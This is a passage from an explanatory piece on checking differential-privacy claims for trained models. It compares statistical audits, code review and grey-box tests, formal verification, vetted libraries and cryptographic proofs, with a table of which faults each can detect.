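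An audit can miss a small violation because its lower bound on ε falls below the true value. Agrawal and colleagues' bounds reach roughly 80% of the true ε in this range, so a developer who claims an ε of 8 but delivers 9 would probably pass. With Mahloujifar and colleagues' method, the true ε would have to be around 15 before the bound exceeded 8.

### Code review and formal verification

Reading the code is often quicker than attacking the model. In the MNIST case, the audit proved that something was wrong, but finding the mistake required reading the code. Checking the length of the batch gradients would also have exposed it. If one record can move a batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records can't be longer than B·s, and the faulty code produced gradients that exceeded this limit.

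Formal verification goes further by proving that a program satisfies differential privacy for all inputs, usually with a specialised programming language. The table compares the approaches.

| Fault | Statistical audit | Code review and grey-box tests | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity or too little noise | Finds large errors | Find it quickly if the test data trigger it | Rules it out |
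| Poor random numbers | Can find it without knowing the cause | A reused seed is visible in the code | Usually assumes perfect noise |
| Wrong batch sampling | Only if canaries go through the sampler, and not always then | The data-loading code shows it | Only if the proof covers data loading |
| Unreported tuning | Only by repeating the whole search | Experiment logs may show it | Covers only the verified program |
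| Program decisions based on private data | Seldom | Find it on the paths tested | Rules it out |
| A step missing from the proof | Only if the score captures the leak | A reader can compare the proof with the code | A proof of the complete algorithm would fail |

Few developers use formal verification, because they would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite existing software in it. As a compromise, Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which restrict developers to vetted operations and track sensitivity automatically. Moving a large existing system to such a library still takes considerable work, so they propose grey-box tests for code that doesn't use one. However, these tests require control over the random numbers and don't yet work for programs spread over many machines.

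A developer can also prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that the training followed a stated algorithm. Such a proof would expose a developer who secretly left out the noise, but not a wrong sensitivity or a missing division step in the algorithm itself, because the software would still be following the algorithm as stated.
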